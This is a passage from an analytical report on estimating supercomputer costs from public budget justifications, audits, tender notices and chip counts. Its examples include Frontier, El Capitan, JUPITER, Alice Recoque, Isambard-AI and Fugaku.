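The choice of final payment year affects the estimate more than most plausible changes to the normal year do. With a normal year of $100 million, the estimate is $565 million if payments ended in FY 2022, $720 million if they ended in FY 2023 and $875 million if they ended in FY 2024.

Lease payments on Frontier may not have ended in FY 2023. The Department planned to finish accepting the machine in FY 2022. If Oak Ridge then leased it for about five years, as it intends to do with Discovery, the payments would run into FY 2027. Oak Ridge's description dropped "system leases" in FY 2024, which might mean that the laboratory had paid off the machine early, or only that someone had edited the text. The joint description of the Oak Ridge and Argonne lines still mentioned leases, though.

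The Department of Energy's *Advanced Scientific Computing Research FY 2026 Congressional Justification* lists Oak Ridge's line at $255 million for FY 2024 and $260 million for FY 2025, and the current request lists $275 million for FY 2026 and $265 million for FY 2027. Adding these four years brings the ten-year total to $2.37 billion. Subtracting $100 million a year leaves $1.37 billion, more than twice the contract value. By the end of that period, the line also funded the Discovery project, and many ordinary costs had probably risen.

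An estimate that matches the contract value is therefore weak evidence that the method worked. A six-year payment period with a normal year of $120 million gives $600 million, but so does a ten-year period with a normal year of about $177 million. An analyst cannot tell from the budget totals alone which pair is closer to the truth, and without the announced contract would have no reason to prefer $600 million.

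A sudden rise in a budget line can help date the payments. Argonne's line rose from $175 million in FY 2023 to $219 million in FY 2024. The Department attributed the increase largely to Aurora's operating costs and lease payments, so the lease payments probably rose by less than $44 million that year, though they could have risen by more if Argonne cut other spending. After Frontier arrived, Oak Ridge's line rose by only $5 million in FY 2023 and then stayed the same for a year.

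For an unknown machine, the full sum is safer than the subtraction, but only if the analyst errs toward including too many years. A sum that stops before the last lease payment is not an upper bound on the full cost.

### Different figures for the same year

The Department publishes a new justification every year, and each edition has figures for two or three fiscal years. The same year therefore appears first as a request and later as an enacted amount, and the two are rarely equal. Oak Ridge's line shows typical differences, in millions of dollars:

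| Fiscal year | Request | Enacted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 200.0 | 199.0 | −1.0 |
| 2020 | 210.0 | 225.0 | +15.0 |
| 2022 | 249.1 | 250.0 | +0.9 |
| 2023 | 247.6 | 255.0 | +7.4 |
| 2024 | 247.6 | 255.0 | +7.4 |
| 2026 | 267.3 | 275.0 | +7.7 |

Congress gave Oak Ridge more than the Department requested in five of these six years, so an upper bound based on requests could be slightly too low. For Frontier, using requests for FY 2019, 2020, 2022 and 2023 would reduce the estimate from $720 million to $697 million.

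A stopgap figure is easier to misread. When Congress has not passed a budget by the start of the fiscal year, it usually passes a continuing resolution, which funds agencies at roughly the previous year's level. The FY 2023 edition has a column headed "FY 2022 Annualized CR", which projects such a resolution over a full year. That column lists $249.066 million for Oak Ridge, which matches the Department's FY 2022 request rather than the previous year's $228.12 million or the $250 million that Congress eventually enacted.

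In the stopgap column, the whole science computing programme stays at its FY 2021 level of $1,015 million, but the facilities get their full FY 2022 request and research gets about $32 million less than the year before. The column apparently shows how the Department planned to divide the money under the resolution, so its figure for a single facility is closer to a request than to an appropriation.

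Some editions also have a "current" column, which shows the budget after later adjustments. Oak Ridge's current figures were $220.1 million for FY 2021 and $240.9 million for FY 2022, both about 3.5% below the enacted amounts. The likely reason is a 3.65% set-aside for small business research, which the Department included in the facilities' funding at the time. Facility operations are excluded from the set-aside according to the notes to the FY 2024 edition, and that year's current and enacted figures are almost identical. The current figure is better for estimating what a facility could spend. Using it lowers the estimate for Frontier by $17 million.

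Two tables in the same edition can also give different figures. In the FY 2022 edition, Oak Ridge's enacted budget for FY 2021 is $228.12 million in the table that explains changes and $229.915 million in the table of facility operations. The total for all facilities is the same in both, so the Department seems to have divided it differently in each table. The next edition uses $228.12 million throughout. The difference is less than 1%, too small to matter here.

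A change of heading can cause a larger error. The figure $154.328 million appears in both the FY 2026 and FY 2027 editions but covers different things. In the FY 2026 edition, it is the request for High Performance Production Computing, a heading that combines $150.328 million for NERSC, the Berkeley centre, with $4 million for a planned data facility. In the FY 2027 edition, it is the enacted amount for NERSC alone, and the broader heading has grown to $170.328 million. An analyst who mistook the broader heading for NERSC's budget in both editions would see an increase of $16 million, of which $12 million was for the data facility.

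### What a project baseline would add

A project baseline, set at CD-2, would remove much of this guesswork. The published data sheet for a baselined project can show approved spending by year and type of work, as well as the total cost. The analyst could then subtract the project's yearly amounts from the facility's line to find the cost of normal operations, which the analyst otherwise has to assume when using the subtraction method.

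The sheet for the Exascale Computing Project shows how detailed such a document can be. In February 2020, the Department approved a baseline of $1,326.2 million for the science programme's part of the project. The FY 2023 edition of the sheet divides this sum among application development, software, hardware research and management. It also lists each year's appropriations, obligations and costs, which can differ greatly. In FY 2016, the project received $146.8 million but incurred costs of only $5.7 million.

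Despite its name, the project did not buy any of the exascale computers. The Department records those purchases in the facilities' budgets, and a formal change to the project in March 2018 reflects this. The $1.3 billion mostly covers software and research, so it is not the price of Frontier and Aurora.

Baselines are more stable than earlier estimates, at least in this case. The project's estimated total rose 15%, from $1,153.5 million in the FY 2018 edition to $1,326.2 million in the FY 2021 edition, then stayed the same for two more editions. The planned data facility had no baseline, and its estimated cost fell from $305 million in the FY 2024 edition to $123 million two editions later, as the Department reconsidered how to build it.

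Even when the total is fixed, the yearly figures can change from one budget edition to the next. In the FY 2022 edition, the Department expected the Exascale Computing Project to cost $345.7 million in FY 2021. In the next year's edition, the figure for FY 2021 was $167.6 million. An analyst who wants the cost of a normal year of operations should therefore use an edition published after that year has ended.

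The FY 2027 edition gives less information about the two machines now entering delivery. The Department asks for enough money to support OLCF-6 and NERSC-10 "at their CD-2 baseline levels" but does not state either baseline. The facility lines cap that year's project spending at $265 million for Discovery and $151 million for Doudna. These caps do not limit the machines' total prices, because most of the lease payments would come later.

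Analysts can also look for baselines in presentations to the advisory committee. According to Helland's slides, Frontier's baseline was approved in March 2019, and Summit's project finished nine months early and $13.5 million below its approved cost. An analyst who also had Summit's baseline could subtract the saving to get the project's final cost. For either machine, the analyst would need to check whether the baseline included the lease.

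## Contract ceilings, budget figures and expected spending: the case of El Capitan

El Capitan's cost is easier to work out than Frontier's because GAO audited the purchase while it was under way. Between March 2019 and April 2021, its staff read contracts, plans and cost estimates that outsiders do not normally see, and interviewed the officials in charge. Most of the money came from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons. The audit contains five cost figures, in millions of dollars:

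| Figure | Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Development ceiling | 105 | The most Cray could receive for research and development |
| Build ceiling | 523 | The most Cray could receive for three pilot systems and the final machine |
| Combined ceilings | 628 | The most the whole Department could pay Cray under both subcontracts |
| Expected spending | 559 | What NNSA thought the Department would actually spend on buying the machine |
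| Budget figure | 600 | What NNSA planned to budget for the system, without site preparation |

The $628 million is an upper bound on payments to Cray under the subcontracts as they stood in 2021. An amendment could have raised it, and NNSA could still have cancelled the machine and paid far less. The figure also excludes anything Cray did not supply, such as electricity and the laboratory's own staff.

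NNSA's own upper bound was lower because it shared the development subcontract with the Office of Science, which funds Oak Ridge and the Department's other science laboratories. Each expected to pay about half. If Cray had earned the full amount under both subcontracts, the Office of Science would have paid $52.5 million and NNSA the rest:

NNSA's share = $523 million + 50% × $105 million = $575.5 million

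The expected spending of $559 million is 11% below the combined ceilings. GAO mentioned the figure only in a footnote and did not explain how NNSA had arrived at it.

The $600 million is harder to reconcile with the subcontracts. It comes from NNSA's budget, so it probably excludes the Office of Science's share, yet it is $24.5 million more than NNSA could have owed Cray. The difference could be a reserve or pay for something outside the subcontracts, such as interest on a lease.

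### Why the budget figure excludes site preparation

The audit attributes the $600 million to NNSA's budget request for fiscal year 2021, but that request, in the Department of Energy's *FY 2021 Congressional Budget Justification* (2020), lists El Capitan at $620 million. GAO explained in a note to its comparison of machines that it had excluded site preparation costs from the request's totals. The adjustment was therefore about $20 million for El Capitan and about $12 million for Crossroads, a smaller machine at Los Alamos, whose total fell from $127 million to $115 million.

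GAO did not explain the adjustment, but it makes the machines easier to compare, because the cost of site work depends on the state of the building and the next machine can often use the same pipes and power lines.

Even the $620 million leaves out some of the building work. NNSA paid for the Exascale Computing Facility Modernization project from its construction budget, and the Department of Energy (2021) reported in the next year's budget request that the project's funding was complete. Livermore doubled its power and cooling capacity so that El Capitan could run alongside its successor, according to The Next Platform's *Lining Up The “El Capitan” Supercomputer Against The AI Upstarts*. Charging all of that work to El Capitan would overstate its cost, because some of the capacity is meant for the successor.

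The $620 million appears in NNSA's capital equipment table, where El Capitan has its own line with a total and a yearly breakdown. The table is therefore a good starting point for an outsider estimating the cost of a weapons laboratory's machine, though it is nearly useless for the science laboratories' machines.

### How El Capitan compares with earlier machines

GAO compared El Capitan with NNSA's three previous large machines. Costs are in millions of dollars and exclude site preparation.

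| Machine | System cost | Peak performance (teraFLOP/s) | Cost per teraFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity | 187 | 41,780 | $4,476 |
| Sierra | 171 | 125,712 | $1,320 |
| Crossroads | 115 | not yet announced | not given |
| El Capitan | 600 | more than 1,500,000 | less than $400 |

The unit price for Sierra appears to be wrong. Dividing $171 million by 125,712 teraFLOP/s gives $1,360 per teraFLOP/s, not $1,320. Sierra's memory capacity, in the next column of the original table, is also 1,320, so someone may have copied the wrong number. The error is only 3%, but it shows that even an auditor's unit prices are worth recalculating.

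El Capitan's budget was larger than the $473 million combined cost of the other three machines. Officials told GAO that the main reason was the need for much more performance. NNSA expected El Capitan to have at least 12 times Sierra's peak performance for about 3.5 times the cost. It also estimated that a full, detailed weapon simulation that took 259 days on Sierra would take 16 to 32 days on El Capitan. That is 8 to 16 times faster, so the gain in peak performance was a reasonable guide to the gain in useful work.

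### A faster machine for the same price

NNSA buys machines whose technology is not yet on the market, so it leaves some design decisions until after the award, which officials call a "late-binding" approach. For El Capitan, they negotiated part of the design with Cray after awarding the build subcontract, and amended the subcontract on 29 July 2020. Officials said the amendment would allow significantly higher performance at no extra cost. The negotiations took longer than planned, and NNSA postponed its decision on whether to go ahead with the full machine from December 2020 to February 2022.

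A late decision of this kind changes the unit price while leaving the total cost alone. NNSA originally required 1.3 exaFLOP/s. The audit's table has a peak of more than 1.5 exaFLOP/s, and the machine that Livermore received has a peak of about 2.8 exaFLOP/s. Its first published LINPACK result was 1.742 exaFLOP/s. At a constant $600 million, the unit price changes as follows:

| Performance figure | ExaFLOP/s | Cost per teraFLOP/s |
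|---|---|---|
| Original requirement | 1.3 | $462 |
| Minimum peak in the 2021 audit | 1.5 | $400 |
| Delivered peak | 2.8 | $214 |
| First LINPACK result | 1.742 | $344 |

The delivered machine cost less than half as much per unit of peak performance as the original requirement implied. GAO did not publish the peak performance expected before and after the July 2020 amendment, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from that amendment.

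By March 2019, Cray had planned a machine faster than the original 1.3 exaFLOP/s, but GAO found that NNSA had not updated its programme documents to match. Even an analyst with the programme plan might therefore have used an outdated performance figure.

An outside estimate of cost per unit of performance can also be right by accident. In 2023, when the first cabinets were arriving, The Next Platform guessed that El Capitan would reach a peak of about 2.3 exaFLOP/s, and its cost comparison implied a price of about $500 million. Those figures give $217 per teraFLOP/s, which is close to the $214 calculated from the budget and the delivered peak only because the price was 17% below the budget figure and the peak was 18% too low.

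### The audit's criticism of the cost estimates

GAO criticized the analysis of alternatives done before the purchase. An agency is supposed to do this analysis before choosing what to buy, to compare the costs, risks and benefits of different ways to meet the need. Livermore considered five options: doing nothing, using cloud computing, upgrading existing machines, buying a standard commercial system, and buying a new leadership machine. The analysis fully met one of the 22 best practices that GAO checked and did not meet seven at all.

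Several of the failures concerned cost. Livermore estimated costs over the machine's whole life but ignored inflation, which officials said they had not considered a factor. It also did not convert future costs into present values, so options with different payment dates could not be compared fairly. The team had no cost estimators and did not test how the results would change under different assumptions. It took its cost range for the new machine from vendors' replies to a request for information, without analysing the uncertainty.

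GAO also objected that the study was not independent, because the laboratory that conducted it, Livermore, was also managing the purchase and would house the machine. Officials acknowledged that they had already decided to buy a new supercomputer and had treated the study as a formality.

NNSA generally agreed with GAO's recommendations, but it promised independent studies only for capital asset projects. That category does not include its supercomputers, which NNSA regards mainly as research and development. This classification is a little odd, given that NNSA lists the same machines under capital equipment in its budget. GAO replied that NNSA's response missed the point of the recommendation, and was still following up in August 2024.

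These criticisms matter more for early cost ranges than for the figures in the audit. The range of $400 million to $600 million per machine that the Department announced in 2018 may have been based on similar replies from vendors, and El Capitan's budget was at the top of that range. The ceilings, by contrast, come from signed subcontracts. Two reviewers from outside NNSA also checked the costs in the vendors' proposals, though only for the option that NNSA had already chosen.

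### The cost at completion

The Department of Energy's *FY 2025 Congressional Justification* (2024) also gives a total of $600 million for El Capitan, with the last money due in fiscal year 2025. The total had hardly changed since the 2021 request, which included site preparation, but the schedule had changed.

| Fiscal year | FY 2021 edition | FY 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2022 | 312 | 288 |
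| 2023 | 135 | 158 |
| 2024 | 50 | 96 |
| 2025 | 20 | 58 |
| Later years | 103 | 0 |
| Total | 620 | 600 |

The last entry in the earlier schedule is easy to miss because it appears in a separate column headed "Outyears". An analyst who added only the individual years would get $517 million and underestimate the total by 17%.

The yearly amounts also don't reliably show when the vendor was paid. The earlier edition assigns $92 million to El Capitan through fiscal year 2020, but by August 2020 NNSA had paid Cray only $11.3 million. NNSA financed the final machine with a lease-to-own agreement, which widens the gap between the budget schedule and the delivery date.

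Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Advanced Simulation and Computing FY25 Implementation Plan* (August 2024) also gives the $600 million total. It lists site work separately, including $22 million to prepare for El Capitan's successor. That is close to the $20 million that GAO removed from El Capitan's total, which suggests the adjustment was about the right size.

Both documents also list smaller machines that use El Capitan's technology. NNSA budgeted $17 million towards Tuolumne, an unclassified system at Livermore that other sponsors also helped fund, and $16.4 million for a test system at Sandia National Laboratories. These are separate computers and do not belong in El Capitan's acquisition cost. Including them would raise the total to about $633 million.

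Both documents are from 2024, before the final year of funding, so they show what NNSA planned to spend rather than what it had spent.

### Which figure to use

In 2021, an outsider should have used $600 million as El Capitan's acquisition cost. This figure includes the hardware and NNSA's share of the engineering, but excludes site preparation. It may also include some maintenance, for which the audit gives no separate cost.

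The 2021 budget figure of $600 million matches the total planned in 2024. The expected spending of $559 million is 7% below that total, and the combined ceilings of $628 million are 5% above it. This is a weak test because both $600 million figures come from the same budget line, which can stay the same even if the buyer spends less.

The audit's other figures give a better idea of the possible error. If the Department spent only the expected $559 million, the $600 million estimate was 7% too high. If NNSA spent its whole budget and the Office of Science paid its full $52.5 million, the Department's total was $652.5 million and the estimate was 8% too low. That total is higher than the combined ceilings, possibly because NNSA's budget covers costs outside the two subcontracts.

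For the hardware cost alone, the $523 million build ceiling is a better upper bound because the other subcontract covered most of the engineering. It is still somewhat loose, since it also covers the three pilot systems.

The unit price was much less certain than the total cost. Dividing $600 million by the 1.5 exaFLOP/s in the audit gives $400 per teraFLOP/s, which is 87% more than the $214 for the delivered machine. An analyst who entered $400 in a price series would have understated the improvement since Trinity by about a fifth, measured in doublings of performance per dollar. GAO avoided this error by writing "less than" $400.

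## Award notices and announced budgets in Europe, Britain, Japan and China

Outsiders learned the ceilings in El Capitan's subcontracts only because GAO audited the purchase. The buyer of a comparable European machine publishes the contract's value, usually within a month of signing. But the press normally reports the budget for the whole project first, and many later articles repeat that larger number as the price of the computer.

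### From call for tender to award notice

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU) pools money from the European Union and participating countries to buy supercomputers. It owns the largest ones and pays half their cost, and a national centre runs each machine.

The purchase of Alice Recoque, an exascale machine for a site near Paris, followed the usual sequence. EuroHPC JU's call for tender, *Acquisition, delivery, installation and maintenance of hardware and software of Alice Recoque* (2024), came out in September 2024 with an estimated value of €354.8 million. Vendors had until the end of October to apply. The buyer then held a competitive dialogue, discussing possible designs with selected candidates before asking them for final bids. *Alice Recoque and AI Factory France beyond Exascale*, a presentation for the French computing agency GENCI (Requena, 2025),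 dates the final offers to late September 2025. In November, EuroHPC JU's *Contract Signed for Alice Recoque, Europe's New Exascale Supercomputer* (2025) announced a budget of €354.8 million for acquisition, delivery, installation and maintenance, the same amount as the estimate in the call for tender.

The initial estimate and the final value also match for two earlier machines. For JUPITER, Europe's first exascale computer, EuroHPC JU's award notice *Acquisition, Delivery, Installation and Hardware and Software Maintenance of JUPITER Exascale Supercomputer* (2023) gives €273 million for both. For LUMI, a machine in Finland, EuroHPC JU's *Acquisition, Delivery, Installation and Hardware and Software Maintenance of Precursors to Exascale* (2020) gives €144.5 million for both. These matches are weaker evidence because the buyer entered both figures after signing, but the likely explanation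 is still that EuroHPC JU fixes the budget and vendors compete on how good a machine they can offer for it.

The scoring for JUPITER fits this explanation. Bidders could earn 50 points for technical design, 50 for total cost of ownership, 12 for services and 16 for European added value and collaboration. They could earn no separate points for a low purchase price.

An analyst can therefore treat the estimate in a EuroHPC call as a good forecast of the contract value, though not of the machine's performance. The notices do not divide the total between hardware and maintenance, so the analyst still has to assume a rate for support. They may also leave unclear whether the total includes optional extras. JUPITER's bidders had to offer an option, worth up to €20 million, to reduce the machine's energy use, and the notice does not show whether the buyer took it up or whether the €273 million includes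 it. A cautious upper bound on the original contract is therefore €293 million.

The values in the notices exclude value added tax (VAT). EU bodies are generally exempt from it, so the values are probably close to what EuroHPC JU and its partners pay.

### Contract values and project totals

Each of the three machines also has a higher announced total. Amounts are in millions of euros.

| Machine | Contract | Announced total | What the total covers | Contract as share of total |
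|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUMI | 144.5 | over 200 | "the whole lifecycle" | under 72% |
| JUPITER | 273 | 500 | System and six years of operation | 55% |
| Alice Recoque | 354.8 | 554 | Five years' total cost of ownership | 64% |

All three contracts include delivery, installation and maintenance. None includes electricity or the operator's staff.

The European Commission called JUPITER's €500 million a "maximum budget" when the parties signed the hosting agreement, before the tender. By October 2023, Forschungszentrum Jülich, the research centre that hosts the machine, described the same sum as the cost of the system and its operation for an expected six years (*Europe's Exascale Supercomputer in Its Starting Blocks*, 2023). The award notice gives a planned lifetime of five years. heise online's *Exascale computer Jupiter* reported that €273 million was for the manufacturer, including five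 years of support, and the rest was for electricity, staff and other expenses. The remaining €227 million comes to about €38 million a year over six years, or €45 million a year over five.

JUPITER's building appears to have been funded on top of the €500 million, though no source confirms this. The machine stands in a data centre made of about 50 container modules, which Jülich ordered under a separate contract. According to Helmholtz's *Next Milestone for JUPITER* (2024), the federal research ministry financed the data centre and split the cost of the technical equipment inside it equally with the state of North Rhine-Westphalia. That arrangement does not mention the EU, which pays half of the €500 million.

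The €554 million total for Alice Recoque is more clearly defined. Requena called it a "Full TCO over 5 years" (total cost of ownership), and GENCI's *EuroHPC JU and the Jules Verne consortium selected Eviden* (2025) describes it as the investment over five years of operations. Subtracting the contract leaves €199 million, or about €40 million a year. GENCI expects the main partition to draw less than 15 megawatts. At an assumed price of €100 per megawatt-hour, a constant 15 megawatts would cost about €13 million a year, so electricity probably accounts for no more than a third of the remainder.

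Site work may account for some of the rest. Over 18 months, the host added 24 megawatts of electrical capacity and a new cooling loop, and put 67 steel pillars under the computer room to support the heavier cabinets. GENCI gave no cost for this work and did not say whether the €554 million includes it.

Project totals also change more easily than contract values. Data Center Dynamics' *EuroHPC JU signs hosting agreement with GENCI for exascale supercomputer Alice Recoque* gave the total as €544 million, €10 million less than GENCI's later figure, while the contract value stayed the same. Greece joined the project in between, which might explain the increase.

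LUMI's total is the vaguest of the three because its announcement put the investment at "over 200 million euros" without giving a number of years. That supports only a rough estimate that the other costs exceed €55 million. For the successor, LUMI-AI, EuroHPC JU (2026) announced a contract of €387.8 million. It has the same coverage as the 2020 contract, so the two can be compared directly, and the new machine costs 2.7 times as much. Comparing the new contract with the old lifecycle total would give a ratio of less than two.

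### Britain's two national machines

British notices appear on the government website Find a Tender. They are as precise as European notices, but tax causes more problems because announcements and notices often treat it differently.

Isambard-AI is a supercomputer for AI research at the University of Bristol. Its vendor, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, said in *UK Government invests £225m to create UK's most powerful AI supercomputer* (2023) that £225 million of a £300 million government investment was for Bristol. The University of Bristol's notice *Isambard AI* (2023), published nine days later, lists the contract value as £175.875 million excluding VAT.

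Tax may explain most of the gap. Adding VAT at 20% brings the contract to £211 million, which leaves £14 million of the £225 million for everything else. This assumes that the announced sum includes VAT and that the university cannot reclaim it. British universities commonly cannot reclaim VAT on research equipment, but that is not certain here. Taking the £300 million as the machine's price would overestimate the contract by 71%.

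Besides the computer, the notice for Isambard-AI's contract lists an early access system, five years of support, a backup power supply, training, eventual decommissioning and one or more "self-contained units" to house the equipment. The contract therefore includes part of the building cost, whereas JUPITER's containers have a separate contract.

Bristol published no call for tender because it bought the machine through a framework agreement, under which a group of universities had already approved a panel of suppliers. It gave the panel two weeks to respond and received one bid. The contract value is still a real price, but competition did little to lower it.

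The total budget for a planned national supercomputer in Edinburgh was much larger than the estimate for its hardware. In 2023, UKRI (UK Research and Innovation, which funds public research) published an early notice for exascale hardware with an estimated value of £348 million excluding VAT. The whole project was worth £800 million when a new government dropped it in August 2024, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Britain cancels $1.7 billion of computing projects*. By then the university had built a £31 million facility for it, according to Times Higher Education's *Edinburgh supercomputer cancellation 'science's HS2 moment'*.

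The government reversed its decision in June 2025. Times Higher Education's *Chancellor restores £750 million fund for Edinburgh supercomputer* (2025) reported a new investment of up to £750 million. In October, UKRI (2025) gave the budget for the computer itself as £300 million to £330 million including VAT. The top of that range is £275 million excluding VAT.

| Edinburgh plan | 2023 version | 2025 version | Change |
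|---|---|---|---|
| Announced total (£ million) | 800 | up to 750 | −6% |
| Hardware excluding VAT (£ million) | 348 | up to 275 | −21% |
| Hardware including VAT (£ million) | 418 | up to 330 | −21% |

The hardware budget fell more than three times as much as the headline figure. The £348 million in the first notice excludes tax, while the £330 million in the second includes it, so comparing them directly would make the cut look like only 5%.

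There may never be an award notice to compare with these estimates. On 30 July 2026, UKRI (2025) amended its notice to declare the contract exempt from the Procurement Act on national security grounds, and told readers to disregard everything else in the notice. The amendment cited recent government guidance but did not name HM Treasury's *Government procurement to prioritise national security* (2026), which had announced a drive to do so six weeks earlier.

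The purchase is going ahead. EPCC (2026), the Edinburgh centre that will run the machine, reported that the procurement started at the end of July and that the centre expects a winner in early 2027. It is also expanding a machine room's capacity from 6 to 30 megawatts. Although the £275 million is an estimate from a notice that its author has disowned, it is still the best public figure for the hardware.

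### Public and company money in Fugaku

Fugaku, which the research institute RIKEN runs in Kobe, was the world's fastest computer on the TOP500 list from 2020 to 2022. Japan's science ministry put its total cost at about ¥130 billion, of which about ¥110 billion was public money. Companies, chiefly Fujitsu, paid the remaining ¥20 billion or so. Fujitsu developed the processor with RIKEN and built the machine.

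Fugaku cost the government ¥110 billion to acquire, but the resources that went into it were worth at least ¥130 billion, so the figure to use depends on the question. Both figures include a large amount of non-recurring engineering, because Fujitsu designed a new processor for the machine instead of buying an existing one. Fujitsu later sold smaller computers with the same chip, so some of the development money also paid for a commercial product. Neither figure includes running costs, which the ministry funds through a separate yearly budget.

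Fugaku's successor, FugakuNEXT, has only a development budget so far. In 2024, before RIKEN had chosen Fujitsu and NVIDIA as design partners, press reports put the government's spending at more than ¥110 billion. This is a planning figure, like the cost range in an American mission need statement, and should not be included in a price series with signed contracts.

### China's announced totals

China published prices for two machines that led the TOP500 one after the other. Tianhe-2, in Guangzhou, cost 2.4 billion yuan, or about $390 million at the 2013 exchange rate. National, provincial and city governments shared the cost. News reports gave this as the price of building the system and did not break it down into hardware, development and site work.

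The cost of Sunway TaihuLight is better documented. Jack Dongarra, one of the compilers of the TOP500, put it at 1.8 billion yuan, about $270 million, in a 2016 technical report on the machine. The sum covered the building, hardware, research and development, and software, but not running costs or maintenance. It is an upper bound on the hardware cost, and probably a loose one, since the research and development included work on a new Chinese processor.

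In 2018, Tianhe-2's operators replaced its Intel accelerator chips with Chinese ones, which raised its peak from about 55 to 101 petaFLOP/s. The original price of 2.4 billion yuan doesn't include this upgrade, so dividing it by the later peak gives a misleading cost per petaFLOP/s, little more than half the original figure.

No comparable figures exist for the exascale machines that followed, Sunway OceanLight and Tianhe-3. Their owners did not submit results to the TOP500 or hold public launches at which a price might have been disclosed. Researchers abroad learned about the machines mainly from scientific papers and from people who had spoken to Chinese colleagues. The United States had restricted exports to several Chinese supercomputing centres in 2015 and to more organisations in 2019 and 2021. The usual explanation for the owners' silence is that they feared publicity would lead to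 further restrictions, though they have not confirmed this.

Pilz and colleagues withheld their methods for finding Chinese machines to protect their sources. They concluded that Chinese owners may have become more secretive but that this had not reduced their dataset's coverage. Outsiders cannot fully check that conclusion without the methods. Even if they are right, finding out what an owner paid is much harder than finding the machine.

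### Four machines on a common basis

To compare prices across countries, an analyst has to remove operating costs and tax, convert the currency and adjust for inflation. The table does this for one machine from each jurisdiction. It converts each price at the average exchange rate for the year of the main contract (for TaihuLight, the year the machine appeared), then adjusts it to 2023 dollars using US consumer prices.

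| Step | JUPITER | Isambard-AI | Fugaku | TaihuLight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced total | €500m | £225m | ¥130bn | 1.8bn yuan |
| Without operations or known tax | €273m | £175.9m | ¥130bn | 1.8bn yuan |
| Year | 2023 | 2023 | 2019 | 2016 |
| Exchange rate | $1.08 per € | $1.24 per £ | ¥109 per $ | 6.64 yuan per $ |
| Dollars of that year | $295m | $218m | $1,193m | $271m |
| US inflation to 2023 | none | none | × 1.19 | × 1.27 |
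| 2023 dollars | $295m | $218m | $1,420m | $344m |

Removing operations matters most for JUPITER. Converting the €500 million directly would give $540 million, 83% more than the contract.

Tax is a smaller problem, but it is unclear whether the published totals for Fugaku and TaihuLight include it. If Fugaku's total includes Japan's consumption tax at 10%, it is 10% too high. China's VAT on equipment was 17% in 2016, so TaihuLight's total could be up to 17% too high.

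The figures in the last row still cover different things. The contracts for JUPITER and Isambard-AI include five years of support. Removing that support, at an illustrative 5% of the hardware cost per year, leaves $236 million for JUPITER and $174 million for Isambard-AI, whose figure still includes its housing. Fugaku's total includes the design of a processor, and TaihuLight's includes both a processor and a building. No split has been published, so any deduction for these would be a guess. Fugaku's $1,420 million is almost five times JUPITER's $295 million, but that ratio is a poor measure of how much more Japan paid for hardware. Counting only the public money would lower Fugaku's figure to about $1,200 million.

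Adjusting for inflation with consumer prices measures what the spending was worth to taxpayers, not what the same machine would cost in 2023. The machine would cost far less in 2023 because computing hardware gets cheaper for a given performance.

### How much the exchange rate matters

The same local price can produce very different dollar figures, even before any adjustment for inflation.

| Local price | First conversion | Second conversion | Gap |
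|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER, €273m | $292m at $1.07 per € | $317m at $1.16 per € | 8% |
| Fugaku, ¥130bn | $861m at ¥151 per $ (2024) | $1,193m at ¥109 per $ (2019) | 39% |
| TaihuLight, 1.8bn yuan | $271m at the 2016 market rate | $450m at about 4 yuan per $ | 66% |

The two euro-to-dollar rates come from press reports on exascale machines. Data Center Dynamics converted Alice Recoque's €544 million to about $582 million, and in September 2025 SpaceDaily converted JUPITER's €500 million to $580 million. The dollar amounts are nearly equal, although Alice Recoque cost 9% more in euros.

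The yen fell much further. Fugaku's public funding and the reported minimum for FugakuNEXT are both ¥110 billion. Converted at 2019 and 2024 exchange rates respectively, they come to $1,009 million and $728 million, a fall of 28%. Part of this fall is a real loss of purchasing power, because FugakuNEXT will use NVIDIA GPUs, whose prices follow the dollar.

The order of currency conversion and inflation adjustment can matter as much as the exchange rate. The table of four machines converts Fugaku's price to dollars first, then applies American inflation, which gives $1,420 million. Applying Japanese inflation first, about 6% from 2019 to 2023, then converting at the 2023 rate of about ¥140 gives roughly $980 million. Both calculations are internally consistent, but the first result is 45% higher. For hardware, converting first at the contract-year rate is usually better, because that rate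 is closest to the one the vendor faced when it priced the chips.

The second conversion of TaihuLight's cost uses purchasing power parity, a rate that reflects what money buys inside each country. This rate suits local wages and construction, which were cheaper in China, so it has some merit for a machine with a Chinese processor and a new building. It would be wrong for imported chips, since the buyer pays the world price. TaihuLight's total mixes local and traded costs, so the right figure in 2016 dollars probably lies between $271 million (the market rate) and $450 million (purchasing power parity), though the market rate is closer to right for most of the hardware.

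Converting the contract value to dollars is more reliable than using the vendor's own dollar figure. HPE's *Hewlett Packard Enterprise wins $160M contract* (2020) gives the value of the LUMI award as "more than $160 million". The €144.5 million in the award notice was worth $171 million at the market rate on the day of signing, about $1.18 per euro, so an estimate of $160 million would be 6% too low.

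## Estimating hardware cost from the number of chips

Many owners announce how many AI chips a machine has but not what it cost. An analyst can then estimate the hardware cost by multiplying the number of chips by a price per chip and adding an allowance for the equipment around them. Pilz and colleagues used this formula for machines without a published cost:

Hardware cost = number of chips × price per chip × 1.64 × 1.23 × 0.85

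The analyst multiplies the total list price of the chips by 1.64 to account for the rest of the server, by 1.23 for the network between servers, and by 0.85 for a 15% discount on large orders. The combined factor is about 1.71, so a machine with 10,000 chips at a list price of $10,000 each would cost about $171 million. If a machine has two types of chip, the analyst adds up the cost of both before applying the factors.

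The formula has no factor for a separate storage system, although storage is part of the hardware cost and can be large. Frontier's storage system has 47,700 hard disks.

### Where the factors come from

Pilz and colleagues adapted the formula from a method that Cottier, Rahman and colleagues developed in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024). The server factor compares the price of a complete NVIDIA server with the price of the GPUs inside it. The ratio was 1.54 for the P100, 1.69 for the V100 and 1.66 for the A100, three successive generations of NVIDIA chip. Pilz and colleagues applied the average to every chip, including those from other makers. (The average of these rounded ratios is 1.63, but the difference is negligible.)

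The network factor is easy to get wrong. Cottier and colleagues estimated that the network accounts for 19% of the final hardware cost, which is not the same as adding 19% to the cost of the servers. If the network takes 19% of the total, the servers make up the other 81%:

Total = servers ÷ 0.81 = servers × 1.23

Multiplying by 1.19 instead would make the estimate almost 4% too low. The full calculation for one chip with a list price of $10,000 is:

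| Step | Factor | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Chip at list price | | $10,000 |
| Rest of the server | × 1.64 | $16,400 |
| Network | × 1.23 | $20,172 |
| Discount | × 0.85 | $17,146 |

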